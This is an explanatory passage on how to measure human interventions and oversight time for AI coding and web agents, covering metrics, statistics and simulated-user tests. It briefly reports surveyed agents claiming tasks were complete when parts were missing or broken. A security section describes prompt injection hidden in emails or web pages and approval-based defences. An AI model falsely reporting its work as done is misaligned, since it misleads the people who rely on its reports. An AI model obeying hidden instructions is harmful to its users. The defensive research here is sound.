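where $N$ is the number of tasks attempted. This is the share of tasks that a person could hand over and not touch again. It is a strict measure, because one trivial approval disqualifies a task. When it comes from logs in which people were free to step in, it is also a lower bound on what the agent could do alone, since users sometimes interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

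*HAS-Bench* separates these cases by comparing performance with and without a human participant. Its rescue rate is the share of tasks the agent fails alone that it completes when a person takes part. If an agent fails seven of ten tasks alone and completes five of those seven with help, the rescue rate is 5/7, or 71%. Some of these rescues may be due to chance, because an agent that fails once can succeed on a second attempt without help. Repeating the unaided runs would show how often that happens.

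*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the source of TCR@*k*, also defines the HITL load, where "HITL" stands for "human in the loop". It is the total number of interventions on the tasks that the agent completed successfully:

$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i:\, s_i = 1} H_i$$

TCR@*k* uses the same formula as the unaided success rate but allows up to *k* interventions per task ($H_i \le k$ in place of $H_i = 0$), and TCR@∞ removes the limit.

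The load leaves out failed tasks because the researchers assumed each approval instead of asking a real person. In most failed runs, they saw the agent repeatedly attempt forbidden actions without making progress. A real person would have noticed and stopped the run, so counting every attempt as an approval would have inflated the load. Excluding failed tasks makes sense for simulated approvals, but in a log of real interventions it omits the effort people spent on those tasks.

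### Ten tasks and two agents

In an example with ten tasks, Agent A fails two and completes the other eight with 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 12 interventions. Agent B has the same results, except that it also fails the task on which Agent A needed 12 interventions.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 8 | 7 |
| HITL load | 21 | 9 |
| Mean interventions per success | 2.6 | 1.3 |
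| Median interventions per success | 1 | 1 |
| TCR@0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TCR@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TCR@2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| TCR@5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| TCR@∞ | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Agent B's load is 57% lower and its mean is half as large, but it does no better on any task. It looks more independent only because the sum excludes its hardest task. A company could improve its average the same way by abandoning difficult jobs early.

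TCR@*k* does not have this fault. Its denominator includes every task, so turning a success into a failure can never raise the score. Another remedy is to divide all interventions, including those on failed tasks, by the number of successes. Suppose people intervened 4 and 6 times on the two tasks that both agents failed, and gave Agent B the same 12 interventions as Agent A on the task that only Agent B failed. Each agent then needed 31 interventions in total. That is 3.9 per success for Agent A, which had eight successes, and 4.4 for Agent B, which had seven, so Agent B correctly scores worse.

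The choice of *k* can still determine which agent ranks higher. A hypothetical Agent C completes five tasks alone and fails the other five regardless of help. Its TCR@*k* is 0.5 at every *k*, while Agent A's rises from 0.3 at *k* = 0 to 0.5 at *k* = 1 and 0.8 with unlimited help. Agent C would suit an overnight job with nobody available to help, and Agent A would suit a team that can answer questions. Plotting TCR@*k* for every *k* shows how the ranking changes with the amount of help allowed.

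A comparison also has to use the same *k* for both agents. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, earlier studies measured security-restricted agents at TCR@0 but compared them with unrestricted agents whose scores effectively allowed unlimited interventions. By that method, Agent A would appear to score 50 percentage points below itself.

None of these measures is an estimate of human time.

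### Why a few difficult tasks make an average uncertain

Agent A's mean of 2.6 interventions per success doesn't describe any of its eight successful tasks well. Five of them needed one intervention or none, and one task accounts for 12 of the 21 interventions. Counts this skewed make the mean unstable, so removing that one task would lower it to 1.3.

Many analysts would estimate the uncertainty with a Poisson model, the standard model for counts of events that occur independently at a constant rate. If the mean is $\mu$, the probability of exactly $h$ interventions is

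$$P(H = h) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^h}{h!}$$

In this model the variance, a measure of how widely the counts spread, equals the mean. Agent A's counts have a mean of 2.6 and a variance of 17.1, more than six times as large. With a mean of 2.6, the model predicts that about 7% of tasks need no intervention, but three of the agent's eight tasks needed none. It also predicts twelve or more interventions in about one task in 50,000, but one of the eight had that many.

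The Poisson model fits badly because tasks differ in difficulty and interventions tend to come in groups. For example, an agent that has misunderstood an instruction may need several corrections. As a result, the model's error margin is too narrow. For Agent A, the standard error (the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average) is 0.57 under the Poisson model but 1.46 when calculated from the actual spread of the counts.

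One remedy is a model with an extra parameter for the additional spread, such as the negative binomial. Another is the bootstrap, which needs no such model. The analyst draws eight tasks at random from the eight, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. She repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With only eight tasks, even this range is rough, and Agent A's average remains uncertain.

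### Repeated runs by the same user or on the same task

An analyst may learn much less from 400 runs by a few people than from 400 runs by different people. The 400 task records that Guo and colleagues collected, for example, come from only 20 people. After nineteen records from a hands-off user, an analyst learns very little from the twentieth.

A standard approximation shows the effect. If each of several users contributes $m$ runs, and the correlation between two runs by the same user is $r$, then $n$ runs carry about as much information as

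$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent runs. With 20 runs per user and a correlation of 0.2, which is an assumed value, 400 runs are worth about 83. If each user always behaved in exactly the same way, they would be worth 20. A company log can be more lopsided still, because a few heavy users may supply a large share of the sessions.

Repeated runs on one task raise the same problem. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) compares two analyses of the same results, one that keeps the runs grouped by task and one that treats every run as a separate task. The two analyses give the same average but different standard errors, because more runs improve the estimate for each task without adding tasks.

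The right standard error depends on what the analyst wants to predict. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, illustrates this. Its baseline agent ran eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of 512 runs each. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results. The study measured success, but the same arithmetic applies to the share of runs with an intervention.

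- If the question is how much the score would change in another session on the same 128 tasks, the standard error is 1.01 percentage points. Most tasks come out the same way each time, so there is little room for chance.
- The simple binomial formula, which treats all 512 runs as independent with one common success rate, gives 1.75 points.
- If the question is how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind, the published figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, because a different set of 128 tasks might contain more or fewer that the agent can solve.

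The simple formula gives a margin that is too wide for the first question and too narrow for the second. People who read an intervention rate usually want to know about future tasks and other users, so they need a wider margin than the formula gives.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran each model five times on 15 tasks in each of three conditions, but treated the task as the unit of analysis. It compared models on the same resampled tasks and described its intervals as approximate because there were only 15 tasks. An analyst of intervention data would also have to group the runs by user.

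### Runs that end before anyone intervenes

If a run ends after an hour without an intervention, the analyst knows only that the time to the first intervention is at least an hour. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

Leaving out censored runs makes an agent look worse than it is. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), a study of walking robots that survey trees, removed every mission without an intervention before plotting the times and distances between interventions. The plotted times are therefore probably too short to represent all missions.

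Suppose a user runs a coding agent six times. In three runs, the user first intervenes after 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Two runs finish after 60 minutes with no intervention. In the last run, the user closes the program after 5 minutes without having intervened. If the analyst keeps only the three runs with interventions, the median time to first intervention is 20 minutes.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, keeps all six. At each intervention, it calculates what share of the runs still under way had got past that point without help, and multiplies these shares together. The abandoned run drops out after 5 minutes, so five runs remain at 10 minutes and four of them continue without help. The next two shares are 3/4 and 2/3:

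$$\frac{4}{5} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} = 0.4$$

The agent therefore has an estimated 40% chance of working for an hour without an intervention, and the median time to the first intervention is 30 minutes.

This calculation assumes the abandoned run would have gone like the others, but people often abandon a run because it is going badly. If the analyst treats the abandonment as an intervention at 5 minutes, the chance of reaching an hour falls to 33% and the median to 20 minutes. Reporting both versions shows how much the results depend on the assumption. A plain count would record the abandoned run as having zero interventions, which would make the agent look better. Deleting abandoned runs can have the same effect.

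### What zero interventions can prove

If an agent completes 60 runs with no intervention, its observed rate is zero, but its true rate may not be. Let $p$ be the chance that a run needs at least one intervention. If the runs are independent, the chance of 60 clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$. The largest value of $p$ that the data do not rule out at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

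$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.049$$

An agent that completes 60 runs without help could still have a true intervention rate of nearly 5%, or one run in twenty. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of runs. Here it gives 3/60, or 5%. By this rule, a tester would need about 300 runs without intervention to show that fewer than 1% of runs need help, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% do.

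Smaller rates are even easier to miss. An agent that needs help in 2% of runs has a 30% chance of needing none in 60 runs. A company that tested ten such agents for 60 runs each should expect about three of them to need no help.

The rule also assumes that the 60 runs are independent. If three users who rarely step in made 20 runs each, the record would be weak evidence of how often other users would step in.

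## How much human time interventions take

An intervention can be a one-word answer or half an hour of debugging, and an intervention rate counts each of them once. Suppose a developer used to intervene four times per run, for three minutes each time. She now intervenes twice, for eight minutes each time:

$$4 \times 3 = 12 \text{ minutes} \qquad 2 \times 8 = 16 \text{ minutes}$$

Her intervention rate has halved, but she spends a third more time intervening. She would save time only if the average intervention now took less than six minutes.

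Interventions can get longer because the agent has improved. A better agent may solve the quick problems itself and leave people only the hard ones. It may also work for an hour before it needs help, so the developer has more to read before giving a useful answer. Removing short interventions can lower the count a lot but save little time. For example, eliminating twelve five-second approvals saves one minute.

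### Neglect time, attention demand and fan-out

Robotics researchers at Brigham Young University developed measures based on time in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to run several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed the main formulas, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, formally defined the two quantities behind them:

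- Neglect time (NT) is the expected time that a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold.
- Interaction time (IT) is the expected time that the person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to peak performance.

Robot attention demand (RAD) is the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, and the rest is free time. Fan-out (FO) is the number of robots that one person can run at once:

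$$\mathrm{RAD} = \frac{IT}{IT + NT} \qquad \mathrm{FO} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RAD}} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a coding agent can work alone for 25 minutes and then needs five minutes of a developer's attention, its attention demand is 5/30, or 17%, and the fan-out is 25/5 + 1 = 6. The developer spends five minutes with each of six agents in turn and returns to the first just as its 25 minutes run out.

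The same formulas apply to the developer whose interventions fell from four to two. Suppose each run takes two hours and the agent waits while she intervenes.

| | Four interventions of 3 minutes | Two interventions of 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 27 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Interaction time | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Attention demand | 10% | 13% |
| Fan-out | 10 | 7.5 |

She can leave the agent alone for almost twice as long, but she can run fewer agents at once. Olsen and Goodrich warned of this, giving the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. The robot might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that its attention demand would go up.

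*AI Agent Autonomy*, a report by Jellyfish Research, part of a company that sells software analytics, uses Claude Code logs to measure the share of each turn in which a person is actively involved, which is close to attention demand. That share was 30% or less in 9% of ordinary turns and in 83% of the longest 0.1%. A low share of a long turn can still be a lot of time. For example, 20% of a 90-minute turn is 18 minutes, while 60% of a one-minute turn is 36 seconds.

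Fan-out depends on the task and the user as well as the machine. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at once. It was 1.46 for a robot that stopped at every obstacle and 5.11 for one that planned a path around nearby obstacles. When they reduced obstacle density from 35% to 22%, the planning robot's fan-out rose to 9.09, although neither the robot nor the controls had changed.

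Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone in a maze until it got stuck. This overestimated how long people would leave it alone, because users who saw the robot heading for a dead end redirected it early, and users who didn't trust it gave it shorter tasks. A test in which a coding agent works with nobody watching could overestimate neglect time for the same reasons.

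### Why fan-out overestimates how many agents one person can run

Crandall and colleagues present fan-out as an upper limit for identical, independent robots. They count robots as independent if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Coding agents working on the same project often don't meet the second condition, because one agent may need another's output or two agents may edit the same file. One developer in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study of developers who run several coding agents at once, found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

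The calculation also assumes that agents never wait for the developer. Six agents with 25 minutes of neglect and five of interaction fill her time completely, so the schedule works only if no two agents need her at once. If the times follow an exponential distribution around those averages, a standard assumption in queueing theory, each agent waits about seven minutes on average whenever it needs her. An average of four agents are then working, compared with five if none had to wait.

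Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

$$\mathrm{FO} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

With four agents, the average wait in the example falls to about 3.2 minutes, and the formula gives 25/8.2 + 1, or about 4. So queueing alone reduces the limit from six agents to four.

Waits can be much longer when the person doesn't realise that a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions. A drone waited an average of 35 seconds when several needed attention at once, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Including all the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped the operator. The 36% reduction was for the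 most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but unnoticed problems were by far the largest source of delay.

Coding agents have the same problem. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question nobody had seen. An agent that has misunderstood its task can be harder to spot than one that has stopped, because it still appears to be working.

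Switching between agents takes time too. Before a developer can help an agent, she has to remember what she asked for and find out what it has done since. If this adds two minutes to each five-minute interaction, fan-out falls from 6 to 4.6 even without queues. Olsen and Goodrich thought this effort was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. Olsen and Wood's races offer some support. When the researchers slowed one type of robot, people kept more of them active, and the average fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44. The estimated effort per interaction also rose by about 40%, as one would expect if it takes longer to keep track of more robots.

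### Time that intervention counts leave out

A person's total time on a task includes much more than interventions:

$$T_{\mathrm{human}} = T_{\mathrm{specify}} + T_{\mathrm{watch}} + T_{\mathrm{intervene}} + T_{\mathrm{review}} + T_{\mathrm{repair}}$$

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects and asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised the work. The researchers identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing code by hand, and updating reusable instructions. An intervention count would mainly include teaching and fixing code by hand.

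Effort can also move from one stage to another. If a developer spends 20 extra minutes on a specification and avoids two three-minute interventions, her intervention count falls by two, but she spends 14 more minutes on the task overall. The extra time may still be worthwhile if the result is better or if she can reuse the specification.

Counts of interventions leave out the time people spend watching an agent, which can be as long as the whole run. According to *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers who used the agent in the code editor Cursor followed its work live for 84% of their prompts, although they could have done something else. They read its explanations or code changes after 75% of its responses. Agents now work for longer, which makes constant watching less practical, so the 84% may not apply to current use.

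Reviewing can take longer than giving instructions. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) measured both for programmers who use software that reads the screen aloud. On average, they spent 11.7 minutes reviewing the AI assistant's responses and a total of 7.5 minutes on about eight prompts. A log of the prompts would therefore have left out about 60% of the time they spent on these two activities. The proportion may differ for sighted programmers, who can skim code more easily.

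More recent surveys also suggest that checking is a large part of the work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers reported that agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. 58% said the same about tracking changes across files, sessions or agents.

Repairs may come weeks after the run ends. In the same survey, 41% of developers often saw agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken, and 65% had noticed their code become more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. Measurements of repair time are scarcer. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) cites an experiment with an early Cursor agent in which developers spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI-written code. That figure covers only repairs made during the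 task, and today's agents are far more capable.

People other than an agent's user also spend time on interventions. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, asked respondents how many hours their own AI tool had saved them or added to their work. That figure leaves out the hours they spent on material that colleagues had produced with AI. If one engineer stops checking her agent's code and a colleague finds the mistakes in review, she spends less time but the team may save none.

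The same survey found that hours are an incomplete measure of effort. Among technical staff who used agents, 31% reported a higher mental load because of them and 51% a lower one. These ratings barely correlated with the hours people reported saving (0.11, where 1 is a perfect correlation). One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

### Supervising several coding agents at once

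When a developer runs several agents at once, it is hard to divide their time between tasks. METR (2026) ran into this problem in an experiment with 57 open-source developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers recorded how long each task took, but some worked on unrelated tasks while they waited for an agent. METR judged the recorded times unreliable for developers who used several agents at once. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour and records an hour for each, the recorded total is three hours, though she worked for only one.

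METR's transcript analysis of its own staff avoids this double counting by counting each ten-minute window of activity once, even if the person types to several agents in it. The heaviest user averaged at least 2.32 main agents active at a time and had the largest estimated time savings. The other six people averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents.

These averages are well below the fan-out of 6 in the earlier example, partly because agents often work for less than 25 minutes before stopping. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' exchanges with coding agents, agents worked for an average of 6.3 minutes after a request to write code. If a developer needs three minutes to read the result and reply, fan-out is 6.3/3 + 1, or about 3. Eight of the 14 developers interviewed by Long and colleagues usually ran that many sessions at once. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*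 (2026) describes runs of 15 to 25 minutes as relatively long and links them to prototypes and advanced users.

Long and colleagues then tested whether a better interface could raise the number. They built a dashboard, ParallelPilot, that shows which agents are running, which have finished and which are waiting for an answer. It also helps the user plan which tasks can run at the same time. Sixteen developers from the company each worked on two small software projects, one with the dashboard and one without. They had 20 minutes to complete six tickets, or written requests for changes, in each project.

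| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents, rated 1 to 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of switching between tasks without progress, rated 1 to 7 | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Feeling of control, rated 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

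With the dashboard, the developers completed 63% more tickets per minute and ran about one more agent at their peak. They also found it much easier to notice when an agent had finished or needed them. Slowness to notice this was the main source of delay in the drone experiment. The small rise in their feeling of control was not statistically significant, and neither was the change in how well they thought their interventions redirected the agents.

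The tracking and switching results are ratings, so they don't measure how many minutes the dashboard saved. The study also excluded code review and merging from the tasks. If each ticket had needed five minutes of review, the average time per ticket would have fallen from about 8.7 to 7.2 minutes, and the 63% gain would have shrunk to about 20%.

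## Tests that control how much help an agent gets

A log of interventions rarely shows whether the agent would have failed without them, but a controlled test can. Researchers give every agent the same tasks, decide in advance who may help and how, and measure success as they allow more help. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks alone and 50 when it may ask two questions per task. The help then lets it solve about 20 more tasks. If next year's agent solves 50 of the same tasks alone, the improvement can't come from easier tasks or more skilful users.

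Researchers have three ways of providing the help:

- **Real participants** overlook errors and change their minds, as users do at work. But they are expensive and differ widely, as Guo and colleagues found with their web users, and in a laboratory they lose little if the agent gets something wrong.
- **Simulated users** are language models that play the person. They can repeat a task with any number of agents, but they may be more patient and better informed than a real user.
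- **Assumed approvals** involve no helper at all, because the researchers treat every request for permission as granted. This leaves out the time an approval takes and the chance that a person would decide wrongly.

### Security labels and assumed approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, which introduced HITL load and TCR@*k*, assumes that a human approves the agent's requests. It addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to an agent in an email or web page. A common defence is to make the agent ask permission before every consequential action, such as sending a message. The researchers tested whether security labels could make some of these requests unnecessary.

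The system labels all data as trusted or untrusted. The user's instruction is trusted, but the body of an incoming email is untrusted because an attacker may have written it. Once the agent reads untrusted text, its later decisions also count as untrusted, and most consequential actions need approval. A second label lists who may read each piece of data. The agent can send a document without approval if every recipient is on that document's list.

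The researchers compared four agents:

- Basic asks for approval of every consequential action.
- Basic-IFC is the same agent with labels, and asks only when an action fails the label check. (IFC stands for "information-flow control".)
- FIDES also hides untrusted text behind placeholders, so the agent can pass an email to another tool without reading it.
- Prudentia, the new agent, knows the label rules and plans around them. Its instructions tell it to finish with as few user interventions as possible.

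They ran all four on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Basic and Basic-IFC both completed 62.5% of tasks, but labels alone reduced the load from 48.2 approvals to 32.4 by making the rule for requesting approval more precise.

The comparison between FIDES and Prudentia depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals, FIDES → Prudentia | Tasks completed with none (TCR@0) | HITL load |
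|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% → 61.4% | 50.3% → 42.5% | 7.8 → 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 64.3% → 69.8% | 50.1% → 59.1% | 18.8 → 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 75.7% → 73.2% | 53.2% → 59.4% | 36.8 → 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% → 80.0% | 57.1% → 72.7% | 41.3 → 7.3 |

The study's headline results are a load up to 1.9 times lower, with o4-mini, and a completion rate without interventions up to 9 percentage points higher, with o3-mini. GPT-5 did better on both, with a load 5.7 times lower and a gain of nearly 16 points. With GPT-4o, the only non-reasoning model of the four, Prudentia's load was three times that of FIDES. Planning around the rules seems to require a fairly capable model, which current agents have.

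On a second benchmark, WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals, while Basic needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 per task. Hidden instructions diverted Basic in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website, and never diverted Prudentia. But the tasks were to upvote a post or comment on one, which an agent can do without reading anything that other users wrote. FIDES achieved similar results for the same reason. These results are therefore weak evidence about how many approvals Prudentia would need when the agent has to act on what an email says.

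### Approving one email in place of ten actions

For jobs of that kind, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which relabels it as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* gives the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. Without an endorsement, the user has to approve all ten actions. Endorsing the email first reduces the ten interventions to one, because the agent can then carry out the whole list without asking again.

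Whether oversight also falls depends on what the approvals were meant to catch. Endorsing the email once may protect against prompt injection better than ten approvals, because any hidden instruction is in the email itself and people who face many approval requests start to approve them by reflex. But an endorsement offers no protection against the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the sixth item in the email is to pay the March invoice and the agent pays the May one. A request to approve the payment would have given the user a chance to notice, but she endorsed the email before the agent had chosen a payment.

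The researchers acknowledge that labels can replace human approval only for security, since a model can still misread a task. They decided against a similar blanket permission for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. An endorsement also makes a single human error more harmful. If the user misses a hidden instruction in the email, the agent trusts it for the rest of the job.

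The experiments don't show how people would handle this trade-off, because nobody read an email or approved an action. To count requests, the researchers could reasonably assume that a person would approve every flagged action in a successful run, since they measured the load without attacks. But a cautious user might have refused a harmless action and made the task fail. The security results on AgentDojo depend on a second assumption, that a person would stop any consequential action an attacker had caused.

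### When more checks take less time

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of interventions with real people. They first watched eight people supervise agents. These users commonly checked the result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it, and the agent redid everything from that step on.

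Their model uses this pattern to choose when the agent should pause for a check. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent gets a step right, $c$ the time a check takes, $d$ the time needed to inspect one step, and $r$ the time the agent takes to redo one. If the first $i$ steps are known to be correct and the next check comes after step $j$, the expected remaining time is

$$T(i,j) = c + p^{\,j-i}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} p^{\,m-i-1}(1-p)\,\big[(m-i)\,d + (j-m+1)\,r + V(m-1)\big]$$

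$V(i)$ is the smallest value of $T(i,j)$ over all possible next checks, and $V$ is zero once the user has confirmed the final step. The term with $V(j)$ covers the case where every step was correct. The sum covers the cases where the first error is at step $m$, so the user inspects the steps up to $m$ and the agent redoes steps $m$ to $j$. The formula omits the time for the agent's first attempt and for the user's explanation of the correction, because neither affects where the checks should go. An algorithm finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step.

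How much time an extra check saves depends on where the agent makes a mistake. Suppose a shopping task has eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If she also checks after step 4, it redoes three steps, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake is at step 8, the agent redoes one step either way, so the extra check saves no time.

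The main experiment had 48 participants and a scripted agent that made errors at fixed points. Each participant supervised a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The schedule reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%). It reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Afterwards, 39 participants (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks.

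The extra interventions shortened the task but probably didn't save the participants any attention. The agent's execution took up 78% of the time on average, and Zhou, Roy and colleagues report that intermediate checks cut the time spent redoing steps by 22% and finding errors by 17%. If the 22% applies to all execution time, these figures imply about 48 seconds less waiting and about 12 seconds more checking and searching for errors per task. A user who does something else while the agent works might prefer the single check.

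The experiment also favoured intermediate checks, because every pair of runs used to calculate the 13.54% contained an error. Extra checks only add time to a run without errors. Under the model's assumption that the agent gets 87.5% to 93% of steps right, the agent would complete only about a third of tasks without a mistake. The same formula would give fewer checks for a more reliable agent.

### A simulated user who may know the answer

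Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (2025) tested how much a simulated user could improve an agent's success. Magentic-UI is a web agent that lets a person edit its plan, answer its questions or take control. The researchers ran it with GPT-4o on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tool use. They tested two simulated users, one running on a stronger model, o4-mini, and one running on GPT-4o with access to a human-written plan for solving each task.

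| Condition | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Questions per task with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | – | – |
| User with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| User with a solution plan | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

With the second user, the agent asked about 0.11 questions per task and solved 71% more tasks than it did alone. Besides answering questions, the simulated user gave feedback on the agent's plan and supplied the final answer whenever the agent had none, which happened in 18% of tasks. The written plans often contained the correct answer. If all the final answers the user supplied were right, the agent itself gave a correct answer in only about 34% of tasks, barely more than without a user. The simulated user also revealed the answer by accident in up to 6% of the tasks that the agent finished.

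*Magentic-UI* describes the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. Real users can offer more kinds of help, but they rarely have a written solution, and they also let mistakes pass. In a separate study with 12 people, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was good enough. Another saw that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial website and trusted them anyway.

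### Replaying real coding sessions

A simulated user can be more realistic if researchers base it on a recorded person. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 109 coding tasks from real sessions between developers and agents. For each task, they worked out what the original developer wanted and what triggered each follow-up message. A language model then plays the developer while a new agent attempts the task. After each of the agent's turns, the model stays silent unless one of those triggers has occurred, in which case it might ask a question, redirect the agent or add a requirement.

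Wu and colleagues score the finished code and separately count the corrections, giving gentle nudges less weight than explicit corrections. Stronger agents generally produced better code and needed fewer corrections. Because the tasks and the simulated developer stayed the same, this is good evidence that a better agent can lower the correction count. It doesn't show how much of a drop in a company's own figures comes from better agents.

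The tasks are also a narrow sample, because only 0.97% of the 11,260 recorded sessions passed the filters. Wu and colleagues excluded sessions where the developer wrote most of the final change and sessions that depended mainly on live services or private credentials. People may help most in these excluded sessions.

Another replay system, *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), has two further limits. Its simulated user asks only for what the recorded user asked for, even when a new agent's work would have led the real person to a new request, which would make the number of interventions too low. The simulated user also reads every tool call and result, while a real developer may skim them, which could make the number too high.

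### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same role with the same agent. The simulated customers were more cooperative and gave more of their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach quietly, while real people were more likely to object. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones.

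This behaviour probably lowers intervention counts as well. An agent needs to ask less when the user volunteers everything at the start, and a user who doesn't object to mistakes makes fewer corrections.

The bias is hard to adjust for because it varies. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's shopping tasks changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with tests on real participants, tests with simulated ones overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest.

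Existing quality checks may miss faults in simulated users. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as pursuing the wrong goal or favouring one agent, and then applied four published sets of checks. Two sets detected six of the faults, one detected five and one detected none. Some combined scores even rose when simulated users were instructed to approve broken work. An agent tested with such a user would seem to need little help, because the user would accept whatever it produced.

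Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own checks, which detected all ten faults. The result is less impressive because they had also designed the faults.

### Whether agents ask when they need to

In the tests so far, less help usually looks like an improvement. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) created tasks on which an agent that asks nothing almost always fails. They took 300 software and database tasks that strong models could solve, and removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races without defining "quick". The agent usually discovers these gaps only after starting work. It can then call a tool, ask_human, which returns the missing fact if the question targets a real gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

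The main measure, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that target a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent can't get a high Ask-F1 by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions and four of them each resolve a different one of five gaps, its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

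In April 2026, the models tested on the database tasks did much worse when they had to ask for the missing facts than when they had those facts from the start. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
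| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

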